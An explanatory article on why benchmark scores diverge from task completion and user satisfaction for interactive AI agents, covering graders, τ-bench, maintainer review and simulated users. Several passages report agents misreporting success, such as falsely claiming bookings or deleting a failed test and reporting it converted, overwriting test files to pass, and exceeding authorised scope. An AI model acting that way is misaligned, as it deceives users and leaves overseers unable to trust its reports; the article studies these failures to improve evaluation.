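# Evaluating interactive and multi-agent AI systems: why task completion and user satisfaction diverge from benchmark scores

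## What a test of an interactive AI system measures

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, which lets it answer questions, write software or hold a conversation. Most people use one through a product, such as a chat assistant or an airline's customer-service desk. Evaluation measures how well the model or the product does its job. The older method is to give the model one question at a time and mark the answer, which is cheap, easy to repeat and good enough for many purposes. But a product also has to find out what a person wants, look things up, change records and give that person a result they can act on. It can do these things badly even when its model has an excellent score, and can still please its users.

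### The parts of a test

In a single-turn benchmark, the model gets one complete question and a grader scores its one answer. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), compares this to a school exam, with a question paper, a marking scale and an examiner. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, each with one correct answer. Code grades the model by comparing its answers with the answer key, and the score is the percentage that match. When an answer can't be checked against a key, the grader may be a person or a second language model working from written criteria.

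An agent is a language model that works in steps: it calls a tool, such as a database search, and uses the result to choose its next step. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into tool calls, returns the results, and supplies the model's standing instructions and its memory of earlier steps. Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that the model's name is not enough to identify what was tested, since memory, tool software and even the stand-in for the user can all change the score. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide a task and exchange messages or share files.

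A turn is one message from the user together with the system's reply. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and its trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript". A grader can read the trajectory, or it can ignore the conversation and check the resulting state, such as a database record. In Anthropic's example, the passenger needs a reservation, but an agent can end the conversation by saying the flight is booked when the airline's database has no record of one.

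Task completion is the share of runs that a named grader judged to have met the user's goal. User satisfaction is how good the user says the interaction or its result was.

### Five measurements of one system

An evaluator can measure the same system in five ways, each closer to ordinary use than the one before:

1. Single-turn benchmark: the model alone gets the whole question in one message.
2. Conversation test: the model alone gets the same facts in pieces, over several turns.
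3. Simulated-user test: the whole system, with its tools and harness, deals with a user simulator, which is a language model with instructions to play the user.
4. Trial with people: the whole system deals with a real person.
5. Questionnaire: that person reports afterwards how it went.

One invented customer, Ines, can illustrate all of them. She holds a basic economy ticket, the cheapest kind, for a Friday flight nine days away, and wants to fly on Saturday instead. Her airline allows changes to basic economy tickets only in the first 24 hours after purchase, and the customer pays any difference in fare. (American Airlines' *Basic Economy* page also sets a 24-hour limit, for tickets bought at least two days before departure.) Ines bought her ticket at 18:00 yesterday and it is now 15:00, so 21 hours have passed. The Saturday seat costs $30 more. The correct result is a changed booking and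 a $30 charge.

For the single-turn benchmark, an evaluator puts the rule, the ticket type, both times and both fares into one question, which asks whether the customer may change her flight and what she must pay. The model answers "yes, $30", which matches the answer key, so it passes.

In the conversation test, Ines gives the same facts over several messages. She opens with "I need to fly Saturday instead of Friday", which is an underspecified request: it leaves out information that the model needs to fulfil it. She then mentions that the ticket is basic economy, and the model replies that basic economy tickets do not allow changes. When she adds that she bought it yesterday evening, the model apologises and refuses again, although it applied the rule correctly when it received all the facts together. The conversation test also requires the model to notice what is missing and revise an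 earlier answer, which it failed to do here.

The conversation test can still be rather artificial. If the evaluator wrote Ines's messages in advance, the model receives the purchase time whether or not it asks. Xuan and Song's group would call such a test sequential rather than interactive, because the model's actions don't affect what it sees next. In the simulated-user test, the model learns the purchase time only if it asks Ines or finds it in her reservation.

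The simulated-user test also includes the agent's tools. The agent can read a clock, and it can look up reservations, search for flights and change bookings in a test copy of the airline's database. The user simulator has a short brief on who Ines is, what she wants and what she will agree to pay. This time the agent asks sensible questions and fetches the reservation, which gives the purchase time as 18:00 local time. The clock tool reports the present time as 20:00 because it is set to Coordinated Universal Time, five hours ahead of Ines. The agent calculates that 26 hours have passed since the purchase and refuses the change.

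The single-turn benchmark could not have exposed that fault, because the evaluator supplied both times correctly. Each tool worked as its maker intended, and the model's arithmetic was correct. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) attributes new kinds of failure to such interactions among an application's components. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) make the general point in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that competence in separate skills does not reliably produce success at the whole task.

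Suppose the airline repairs the clock and has the real Ines use the system. The agent finds the Saturday seat and writes her a long message. It opens with "I can move you to Saturday", goes on to baggage and seat selection, and ends by asking her to reply YES to accept the $30 charge. Ines reads the first line, assumes her flight has been changed and closes the window, so the booking stays on Friday. She is a normal customer, but a simulated user that reads every message to the end would have typed YES. Simulated users differ from real ones in ways like this, and people using a capable model can do far worse than the model does alone.

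The last measure is a questionnaire. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote one for people who had just used an AI application to plan a meal or a trip. They rated the information on a seven-point scale from "dissatisfying" to "satisfying", and said whether they thought they had done the task quickly and would use the application again. Ines, who believes she is flying on Saturday, gives a six, but she would answer differently at the check-in desk after finding out that she isn't.

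### What the gaps between measurements reveal

Each measurement adds something to the one before, so the drop between them shows roughly where failures arise. In an invented example, the airline prepares 100 cases like Ines's and recruits people to act them out for the trial. The model gets 96 right on the single-turn benchmark and 88 in conversation. The whole system completes 75 with a simulated user and 60 with real people. Conversation accounts for a loss of 8, the step to tools and a simulated user for 13, and the step to real people for another 15. If the airline had looked only at the benchmark, it would have expected 4 failures instead of the 40 that occurred with real people.

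The subtraction works only if the cases, the model and its settings stay the same throughout, and if the graders are comparable. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to keep scoring criteria and graders identical whenever they compare results. The criteria differ here, because "Yes, $30" earns full marks on the single-turn benchmark, while the simulated-user test requires a changed booking. Part of the loss of 13 may therefore come from a harder standard. The evaluator can account for this by also recording, in every test, whether the system reached the right decision about the rule and the price.

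The move to the simulated-user test also changes the tools and the user at the same time. If the simulator gives the wrong purchase date for Ines, the agent may fail even if it works correctly. Reading the trajectories will usually show what caused the failure. Another way to find the cause is to switch off or replace one part, run the cases again and see what changes, which IMDA calls component testing. Correcting the clock and repeating the test would show how many of the 13 were due to the clock error.

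Interaction can also improve results. A real customer may notice that the agent has picked the wrong Saturday and correct it, and the model may be able to search for a fare instead of guessing. A net loss of 8 cases could be ten lost and two gained, so it helps to compare results case by case as well as in total. Language models also vary from run to run, so a gap of two or three cases may disappear on a second run.

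The questionnaire result cannot be included in this subtraction because it is a rating, such as six out of seven, which is on a different scale from the share of completed runs, such as 60 per cent.

### Completed or not, satisfied or not

A user can be satisfied when the task failed or dissatisfied when it was completed, so there are four combinations of completion and satisfaction. In the table, the grader checks whether the airline's database has Ines on the Saturday flight at the correct price.

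| | Ines is satisfied | Ines is dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Booking changed | The agent asks one question, names the $30, gets her agreement and moves the booking within two minutes. | The agent moves the booking correctly, after she has typed her reservation number three times and waited twenty minutes. |
| Booking not changed | The agent tells her that she is now on the Saturday flight. It never called the tool that changes bookings. She thanks it. | The agent misreads the clock and refuses. She gives up and telephones the airline. |

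The annoyed customer with a correct booking had a high interaction cost, which is the writing, reading, waiting and correcting that a run requires of the user. Checking the database cannot detect that cost. Usability specialists have long distinguished between the result, the effort it takes and the user's satisfaction. The table of contents that DIN, the German standards body, gives for the international standard ISO 9241-11 lists effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction as separate outcomes of use, with time and human effort under efficiency.

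The satisfied customer without a booking is the more worrying case, because her rating rests on a false belief. But a customer can also be satisfied with a failed run without believing anything false. Suppose Ines bought her ticket 30 hours ago and the agent changes it as she wanted, against the airline's rules. A grader built on those rules fails the run, while one built on her wishes passes it. If the agent correctly refuses, the verdicts are reversed, and Ines is annoyed even though the agent did its job. A figure for task completion therefore means little unless the reader knows who or what graded the runs.

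Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in a test of customer-service agents where its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test as written counted the run as a failure, even though the simulated customer ended up better off.

### Choosing a system and releasing one

People make decisions based on these scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in January 2026, lists procurement among the uses of evaluation reports but acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from the government-backed Singapore AISI, says that a high leaderboard rank does not guarantee that a model, or a product built on it, is fit for deployment. Its examples of customer service failures include inventing a refund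 policy and claiming to have taken an action that never happened.

A buyer who relies on a single-turn benchmark may choose the wrong model. If one model beats another by two points on the benchmark but seldom asks when the customer bought the ticket, the airline may well be better off with the lower-scoring model. To find out, the airline has to build at least a rough version of the system around each model and test it with its own rules and its own kinds of customer.

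The gaps matter to a team about to release a system because they call for different repairs. Poor results on the single-turn benchmark suggest a different model. If the large loss is in conversation, instructing the system to establish the ticket type and purchase time before answering might fix it. An engineer can fix the faulty clock in an hour, and a button can replace the unread request for a YES. A team that knows only the overall failure rate could easily pay for a stronger model and leave the clock unfixed.

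However, trials with people are slow and expensive, whereas a team can repeat automated tests thousands of times before any customer sees the product, so it makes sense to use automated tests first to find the faults they can catch. IMDA lists user simulation, pilots with early users and side-by-side comparisons of two versions among the options before release. After release, a team can use ratings and complaints, which Anthropic describes as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. They also miss the customer who wrongly believes that she is flying on Saturday, because she has no reason to complain until she reaches the airport. The airline therefore has to check good ratings as well as bad ones against its reservation records.

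## Deciding whether a task was completed

The airline can check a customer's rating against its reservation records only if someone has decided what the records should contain. Evaluators mostly use four kinds of grader: a program that compares the final state of a database with the expected state, automatic tests that run the code an agent wrote, a language model that scores the run against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and a human expert. The first two cost nearly nothing to run, but they check only what someone thought of in advance. An expert can notice almost anything, but is slow and expensive, and may disagree with other experts. A language model can judge wording and conduct for the price of a model call, but it makes mistakes.

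### Checking the database: τ-bench

Many tests of customer-service agents follow a design that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *τ-bench*. The Greek letter tau stands for "tool-agent-user". The benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline, each with its own database, rules and tools. One of the shop tasks runs like this:

1. The user simulator gets a brief that the agent never sees. It plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she will take whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts.
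2. The agent gets the shop's policy document. Customers can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Mei has to choose.
3. The agent also gets 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. Some rules are built into the tools, which reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, for example. The agent has to apply the other rules itself.
4. The two converse until the simulator sends a stop signal.
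5. A program compares the database with the one correct result, in which the bottle is marked for return, the refund goes to Mei's credit card and nothing else has changed. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts she asked about.

Each of the two checks gives 0 or 1, and the program multiplies them. An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions the 41.64 therefore scores zero.

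This only works if exactly one final state is correct, so most of the work is in writing the tasks. Yao and colleagues drafted each brief, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and removed ambiguities, such as an unstated payment method that would let the simulator choose differently each time. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that the agent rarely or never solved. After that, grading a run takes almost no effort, and the agent can word its messages in any way. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks and 35 per cent of the airline tasks.

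A database comparison detects when an agent announces a return it never made, or makes the return but also cancels something else. It misses anything not recorded in the database, including the effort required of the customer and some policy breaches. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can skip this step and still pass. People who read the conversations do not always agree with the automatic verdict, a problem related to the simulated user.

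### When the user can act too: τ²-bench

Mei can only talk to the agent, but a customer whose phone has no signal also has to act, for example by turning off airplane mode, which the support agent can't do for her. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built this situation into *τ²-Bench*, which adds a telecom company to the shop and the airline. In the telecom tasks, the user simulator has 30 tools of its own, half for reading the state of a mock phone and half for changing it. The agent can switch on roaming in the customer's account, but it has to talk her through every check or change on the phone itself.

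The telecom tasks also have a different grader. A program builds each task from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, a function that repairs it, and an assertion that checks whether some condition holds at the end. If the fault is that airplane mode is on, the assertion might be that the phone has service. The program confirms that the repairs satisfy all the assertions and that the task remains unsolved until the last repair. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks this way, without annotating each by hand, and chose 114 of them.

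An assertion is more lenient than a comparison of the whole database because any route that restores the service will pass. However, a harmful side effect will also pass unless an assertion covers it. Other tasks can combine assertions with the two original τ-bench checks, a list of tool calls that must appear in the trajectory, or a condition written in plain language, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem."

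Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a user, giving the agent control of all the tools. Success was around 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to guide a user. The goal was the same in both conditions, so a stricter standard can't explain this drop, though it could explain part of the airline's loss in the previous section.

### Failing good work and passing bad work

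A grader can fail a valid solution, which lowers the measured completion rate, or pass an invalid one, which raises it. A benchmark can easily contain both errors.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives an example of a valid solution that would fail. SWE-bench is a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. An agent reads a problem's description and writes a patch, which is checked with tests taken from the original human fix. One test required a warning message with the exact wording that developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't read, so an agent could fix the problem properly and still have almost no chance of passing.

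For the opposite error, the best evidence is an audit of ten widely used agent benchmarks by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They looked for two faults. In seven benchmarks, an agent could solve some tasks without the ability that the benchmark was supposed to measure, or could have the ability and find the task impossible. Seven had graders whose verdict did not reliably match success. All ten fell short in how they reported results, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their own design. Zhu and colleagues then measured how much some of the faults mattered:

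| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Some tasks call for a refusal, so an unchanged database passes | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| τ-bench, shop | The same | An agent that does nothing scores 6% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the numbers but never the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
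| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Text search ignores wrong extra material; the language-model judge accepts empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low for one agent on those tasks |

On τ-bench's airline tasks, the silent agent beat GPT-4o, which scored 35 per cent. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could do slightly better still by reciting the entire database to the customer. The search for required text then always finds a match, which raises the scores to 40 per cent on the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent on the retail tasks.

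The problem persists with newer models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 14 evaluations on the 50 airline tasks, using a different harness. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54 per cent at a cost of $180, GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 30 per cent, and DeepSeek R1 scored 10 per cent. An agent that did nothing would have scored 38 per cent at no cost. That doesn't make it more useful than GPT-5, because it can pass only the 19 tasks in which leaving the database alone is enough. But GPT-5 passed only 15 tasks, so it must have failed at least four of those 19, most likely by changing a booking that it should have left alone. Evaluators should report the tasks that call for action separately from those that call for a refusal, because a single percentage hides these differences.

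Zhu and colleagues also showed that such faults are often easy to fix once found. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. For one kind of attack, its grader checked the database log for the command SLEEP, which can appear there without running. This fault alone inflated scores by 32.5 points.

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Leading models' pass rate on it had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, which was that 200 were broken. Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task independently of the agents and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew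 its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

Some of the broken tasks have tests that require details missing from the instructions, so valid work fails. Others have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes. If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may reflect good work, but we can't tell how many from the score.

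### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Tests catch code that crashes or gives wrong results, and they can do so in minutes for every new model. But even sound tests don't usually check whether another programmer could understand the code, or whether it is documented and follows the project's conventions. Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, care about all of these when they decide whether to merge a patch.

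METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared whether code passes tests with whether it is ready to merge. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects. It passed the original developers' tests in 38 per cent of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, about a third of the time the human developers had needed for the whole task. Four patches is a very small sample, though, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

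The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was much better designed. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. A model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50.

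After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 points below the test score, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The tests rarely rejected valid work. Maintainers also looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and they found only one such case.

The gap has two causes. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others worked but were badly written, which the tests were not designed to detect. Bad writing matters to a company that has to maintain the code for ten years, but a user who wants a script for one afternoon can ignore it.

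The comparison was also somewhat harsh on the agents, since each had one attempt and couldn't revise its work after a review, as human developers normally do. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that agents' pull requests succeed when the agent works through reviewers' comments until the code meets their expectations. METR itself says better instructions might solve many of the quality problems.

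The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, covers models from late 2026. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has an interest in the results. According to its *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects, and each task took 40 hours of work. Cognition reports that the resulting grader passes bad work 81 per cent less often than the tests in SWE-Bench Pro. The October version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5 per cent on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8, down from 54.6 and 53.3 on the previous version.

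The 45.5 per cent figure is a weighted score, not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. Each patch earns points for the criteria it meets, weighted by importance, but gets zero if it fails a criterion that the maintainers marked as blocking. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition reports a separate pass rate for the earlier version. The scores indicate that the best current models often fall short of what maintainers want on hard tasks. We can't use them to judge whether METR's gap has narrowed, because the tasks and scoring differ from METR's.

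One expert's yes or no is also a noisy measurement. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of the human patches, even though their own projects had already accepted them. Many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable. A rubric reduces the noise by making reviewers look at the same points, but it misses anything left out of it.

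### Language models as graders

When a language model applies the rubric, an evaluator can grade thousands of conversations without hiring people to read them. The model can assess things that no database contains, such as whether the agent explained a refusal or stated the price before asking for agreement. It can also make errors that a database comparison can't. Zhu and colleagues note that these judges' accuracy varies by field, and recommend a pilot to measure how often a judge agrees with people and with itself. They also want evidence that an agent can't raise its grade by writing text meant to influence the judge.

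A judge that sees only the agent's last message cannot tell a real booking from an invented one. Giving it the trajectory and the final database record solves this problem, but long trajectories cost more to process and contain more details that the judge can overlook.

### Refusals, permission and false reports

In the earlier case, Ines bought her ticket 30 hours ago and the agent should refuse to change it. A database check will pass an agent that looks up her reservation and explains the rule, but it will also pass one that never replies. The evaluator can add a rubric item that requires the correct reason. It takes less work to pair the task with a second one in which Ines bought the ticket 21 hours ago, and to give credit only if the agent gets both right. An agent that always refuses or always agrees then fails every pair.

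Refusing a request may not be enough either. To complete the task in one τ-bench example, the agent has to refuse to change a basic economy ticket and then offer to cancel the reservation and book a new one, which the policy allows.

Permission is harder to grade because the database check can be wrong in both directions. Ines has to agree to the $30 charge before the agent takes her money. If the agent asks and the run ends before she answers, her booking is unchanged and the grader records a failure, even though the agent acted correctly. If the agent charges her without asking, the grader records a success. Xuan and colleagues make the general point that two runs can reach the same final state with very different risks, yet most interactive benchmarks score only the outcome. An evaluator can deal with this by adding a third verdict, "correctly waiting", and by checking the order of events.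 A program can check whether Ines sent a message before the charge, but a person or a language model has to decide whether that message gave permission.

Some tests check whether an agent stays within its permission. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one in which the model faces a difficult or impossible task and the evaluator records whether it goes beyond the target it was authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but an agent that does nothing would also score zero. Evaluators also need the newer model's completion rate on similar tasks that it can solve within its permission to know whether it stops at the right time.

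A grader can detect a false report of success by checking the database instead of relying on what the agent says, but many tasks have no database to check. If someone asks an agent to review 40 files, the product is a report, which may look fine whether or not the agent read the files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their trajectories. Twelve leading models reviewed collections of files that contained planted defects. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files, so about 55 per cent of all runs produced a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything.

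The figure seems to be far lower in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2 per cent. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests had been converted. But Tosato set reviewing jobs that encourage skimming and counted every undisclosed gap, while Zhang counted only severe cases across whatever work people were doing.

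It makes sense to record whether the agent's report was true separately from whether it completed the task. The user can try something else if the agent admits that it failed, but not if it falsely reports success.

### Measuring a grader's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a grader is wrong can correct for it. Suppose the airline runs its agent 1,000 times and an automatic grader passes 700 runs. The airline could proceed as follows:

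1. Write down what counts as completion before reading any runs, including what the agent must do when it refuses or needs permission.
2. Test the grader on agents whose results are known. A script that carries out the reference solution should pass every task. Agents that do nothing or recite the database should fail, and any task they pass needs a better check.
3. Draw 100 runs at random from the 700 passes and another 100 from the 300 failures.
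4. Have two people who know the airline's rules label each run from its trajectory and final database record, without seeing the grader's verdict. They should note how often they disagree before they settle on a label. At five minutes a run, this takes about 33 hours of work in total.
5. Scale the labels up to all 1,000 runs.

Suppose the labellers find that the task was really completed in 80 of the 100 passed runs and 10 of the 100 failed ones. The table applies those proportions to the 700 passes and 300 failures.

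| | Really completed | Not completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passed | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Grader failed | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 590 | 410 | 1,000 |

The grader failed 30 of the 590 completed runs (5 per cent) and passed 140 of the 410 uncompleted ones (34 per cent). Correcting for these errors lowers the completion rate from 70 per cent to 59. The corrected rate has a margin of error of about six points because the labellers saw only 200 runs.

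The airline can reuse the two error rates on a later batch. Call the true completion rate *c*, the rate of failing good runs *f* and the rate of passing bad runs *p*. The share of runs that the grader passes, *g*, consists of the good runs it doesn't fail and the bad runs it lets through:

*g* = *c*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *c*)*p*

Solving for the true rate gives:

*c* = (*g* − *p*) / (1 − *f* − *p*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the grader passes 80 per cent of runs by an improved agent, the corrected rate is (0.80 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.34), or about 75 per cent. The corrected rate rose by about 16 points, compared with 10 for the automatic score, because passing a third of the bad runs shrinks the measured difference between the two agents.

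This shortcut assumes that the improved agent makes the same kinds of mistake as the old one. If it has learned to refuse everything, the grader will pass far more than 34 per cent of its bad runs, and the formula will overstate its completion rate. The airline should therefore label a fresh sample of runs whenever it changes the model or rewrites the agent's instructions. If it fixes the grader after reading the disagreements, it also needs to remeasure the error rates, using runs that played no part in the fix.

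## Simulated users and how far they match real ones

Correcting for a grader's mistakes gives the airline an accurate completion rate for the conversations it tested. If a language model played the customers in those conversations, the rate may still be wrong for real customers.

### Building a simulated user

Evaluators simulate users mainly because testing with real people is slow. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks from τ-bench's online shop. At that pace, running all 165 τ-bench tasks once would take about 26 hours of participants' time, and comparing ten agents with three runs each would take about 770 hours. A simulator can also play the same customer again with no memory of the last conversation, which a person can't do.

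The simulator is usually an ordinary language model with a written brief that the agent never sees. A brief for Ines might contain:

- Goal: fly on Saturday instead of Friday.
- Facts: a basic economy ticket, bought at 18:00 yesterday, and the reservation code.
- Limits: pay up to $50 more and refuse anything above that.
- Persona: write short, informal messages and skim long replies.
- Disclosure: give the purchase time only if the agent asks.
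- Stopping: end the conversation once the agent confirms the change, or after it has refused twice.

Without the disclosure rule, the simulated Ines might open with her purchase time, and the agent would never have to ask for it.

A simulated customer's brief has to settle every choice the agent might offer. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) report in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of τ-bench, that about 10 per cent of the original airline and shop tasks were invalid, in some cases because the brief did not specify which payment card to use.

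Evaluators can also base a brief on a real conversation. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, had a language model read sessions in which people built apps, images and documents with an agent, and extract each person's goal, constraints, style and stopping condition. One brief described a gamer with no coding background who wanted an aiming overlay for a shooting game, wrote tersely and would stop once the app worked without their having to edit any files. Briefs extracted this way can wrongly attribute the agent's ideas to the user. In another session, the original agent had suggested two particular speech models, and the brief listed them as the user's requirements.

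### Harmless errors and decisive ones

If the simulated Ines thanks the agent four times, the outcome of her booking still depends on what the agent does. But if she gives the wrong purchase date, accepts a $90 charge or leaves before typing YES, she determines the outcome herself. Barres and colleagues made a similar distinction when they reviewed τ²-bench conversations by hand. They found fewer simulator errors in the telecom tasks, where the simulator uses tools to read the state of a mock phone instead of relying only on its brief.

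Zhou, Hsu and colleagues give several examples of decisive errors by simulators that were supposed to behave normally:

- A real user asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. The simulated version called the package "perfect" when one agent delivered the two image files, and used the same word when another delivered only instructions for making them elsewhere.
- A user repeatedly asked for an image in 8K resolution. The simulator noticed that the image was far smaller, dropped the requirement and approved it.
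- A user wanted an app for free phone calls. When the agent said it couldn't build one, the simulator asked for a calculator instead.
- The gamer with no coding background told the agent which function calls to fix in which file.

The gamer's help makes the agent look more capable than it is. The calculator request could do the same, since a calculator is much easier to build.

Yano and colleagues estimated how often the simulator is to blame for a failure. They ran each task three times and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attribute every failed run to the agent, the simulated user or the test itself. These are the results for two agents on the 342 runs in the Japanese shop:

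| Agent | Passed | Agent failed | Simulated user failed | Test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2-FP8 | 279 | 23 | 36 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 291 | 29 | 16 | 6 |

Qwen scores 85.1 per cent and GLM 81.6, but the simulator caused 36 of GLM's 63 failures. Without the runs that the simulator spoiled, GLM leads by 91.2 per cent to 89.3. Both differences are small, but a buyer choosing between the two could easily have picked Qwen because of the simulator's mistakes.

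The simulator caused failures much less often elsewhere, with five and three in 150 airline runs and two and none in 342 telecom runs. The shop figures might have been better in English, because Yano and colleagues think the simulator follows its instructions less faithfully in Japanese. But they classified only failed runs, so their count leaves out any simulator errors that helped an agent pass.

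### The same tasks with 451 people

An evaluator can tell from reading conversations that a simulator broke its brief, but has to give people the same brief to find out whether the simulator behaves like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The study recruited 451 people in the United States to read a customer's brief, chat with the agent as that customer and fill in a survey. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so only the user changed.

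Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared behaviour on four dimensions: communication style, how users give information, clarification, and reaction to errors. Programs counted features of the users' messages, mostly by matching words and phrases. The table gives some of the larger differences.

| Dimension | Feature | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
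| Communication style | Messages with polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Identifiers per message, such as order numbers | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Error reaction | Messages that try a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, a customer named Daiki Johnson returns an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only those. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. GPT-4o finished in three turns, and the person took eight.

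These habits make the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode". The agent completed less than 63.6 per cent with each of four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute these low rates to the models' difficulty in following a complex brief, so the rates aren't a sign of realism. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

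### Calibration error

An average can hide how badly a simulator predicts results with people, because it may be too lenient on some tasks and too harsh on others. Calibration error prevents these mistakes from cancelling out. An evaluator sorts the tasks into groups by difficulty, takes the gap between the two success rates in each group, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the tasks:

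calibration error = Σ *w* × |*s* − *h*|

Here *w* is a group's share of the tasks, *s* is the agent's success rate with the simulator and *h* is its success rate with people. Suppose the airline has 100 tasks in three groups:

| Difficulty | Share of tasks | Success with simulator | Success with people | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 95% | 85% | 10 | 3 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 20 | 10 |
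| Hard | 0.2 | 20% | 35% | 15 | 3 |

The calibration error is 3 + 10 + 3 = 16 points. The overall success rates differ by only 10 points, at 72.5 per cent with the simulator and 62.5 per cent with people, because the simulator underestimates success on hard tasks, which partly offsets its overestimates on the others.

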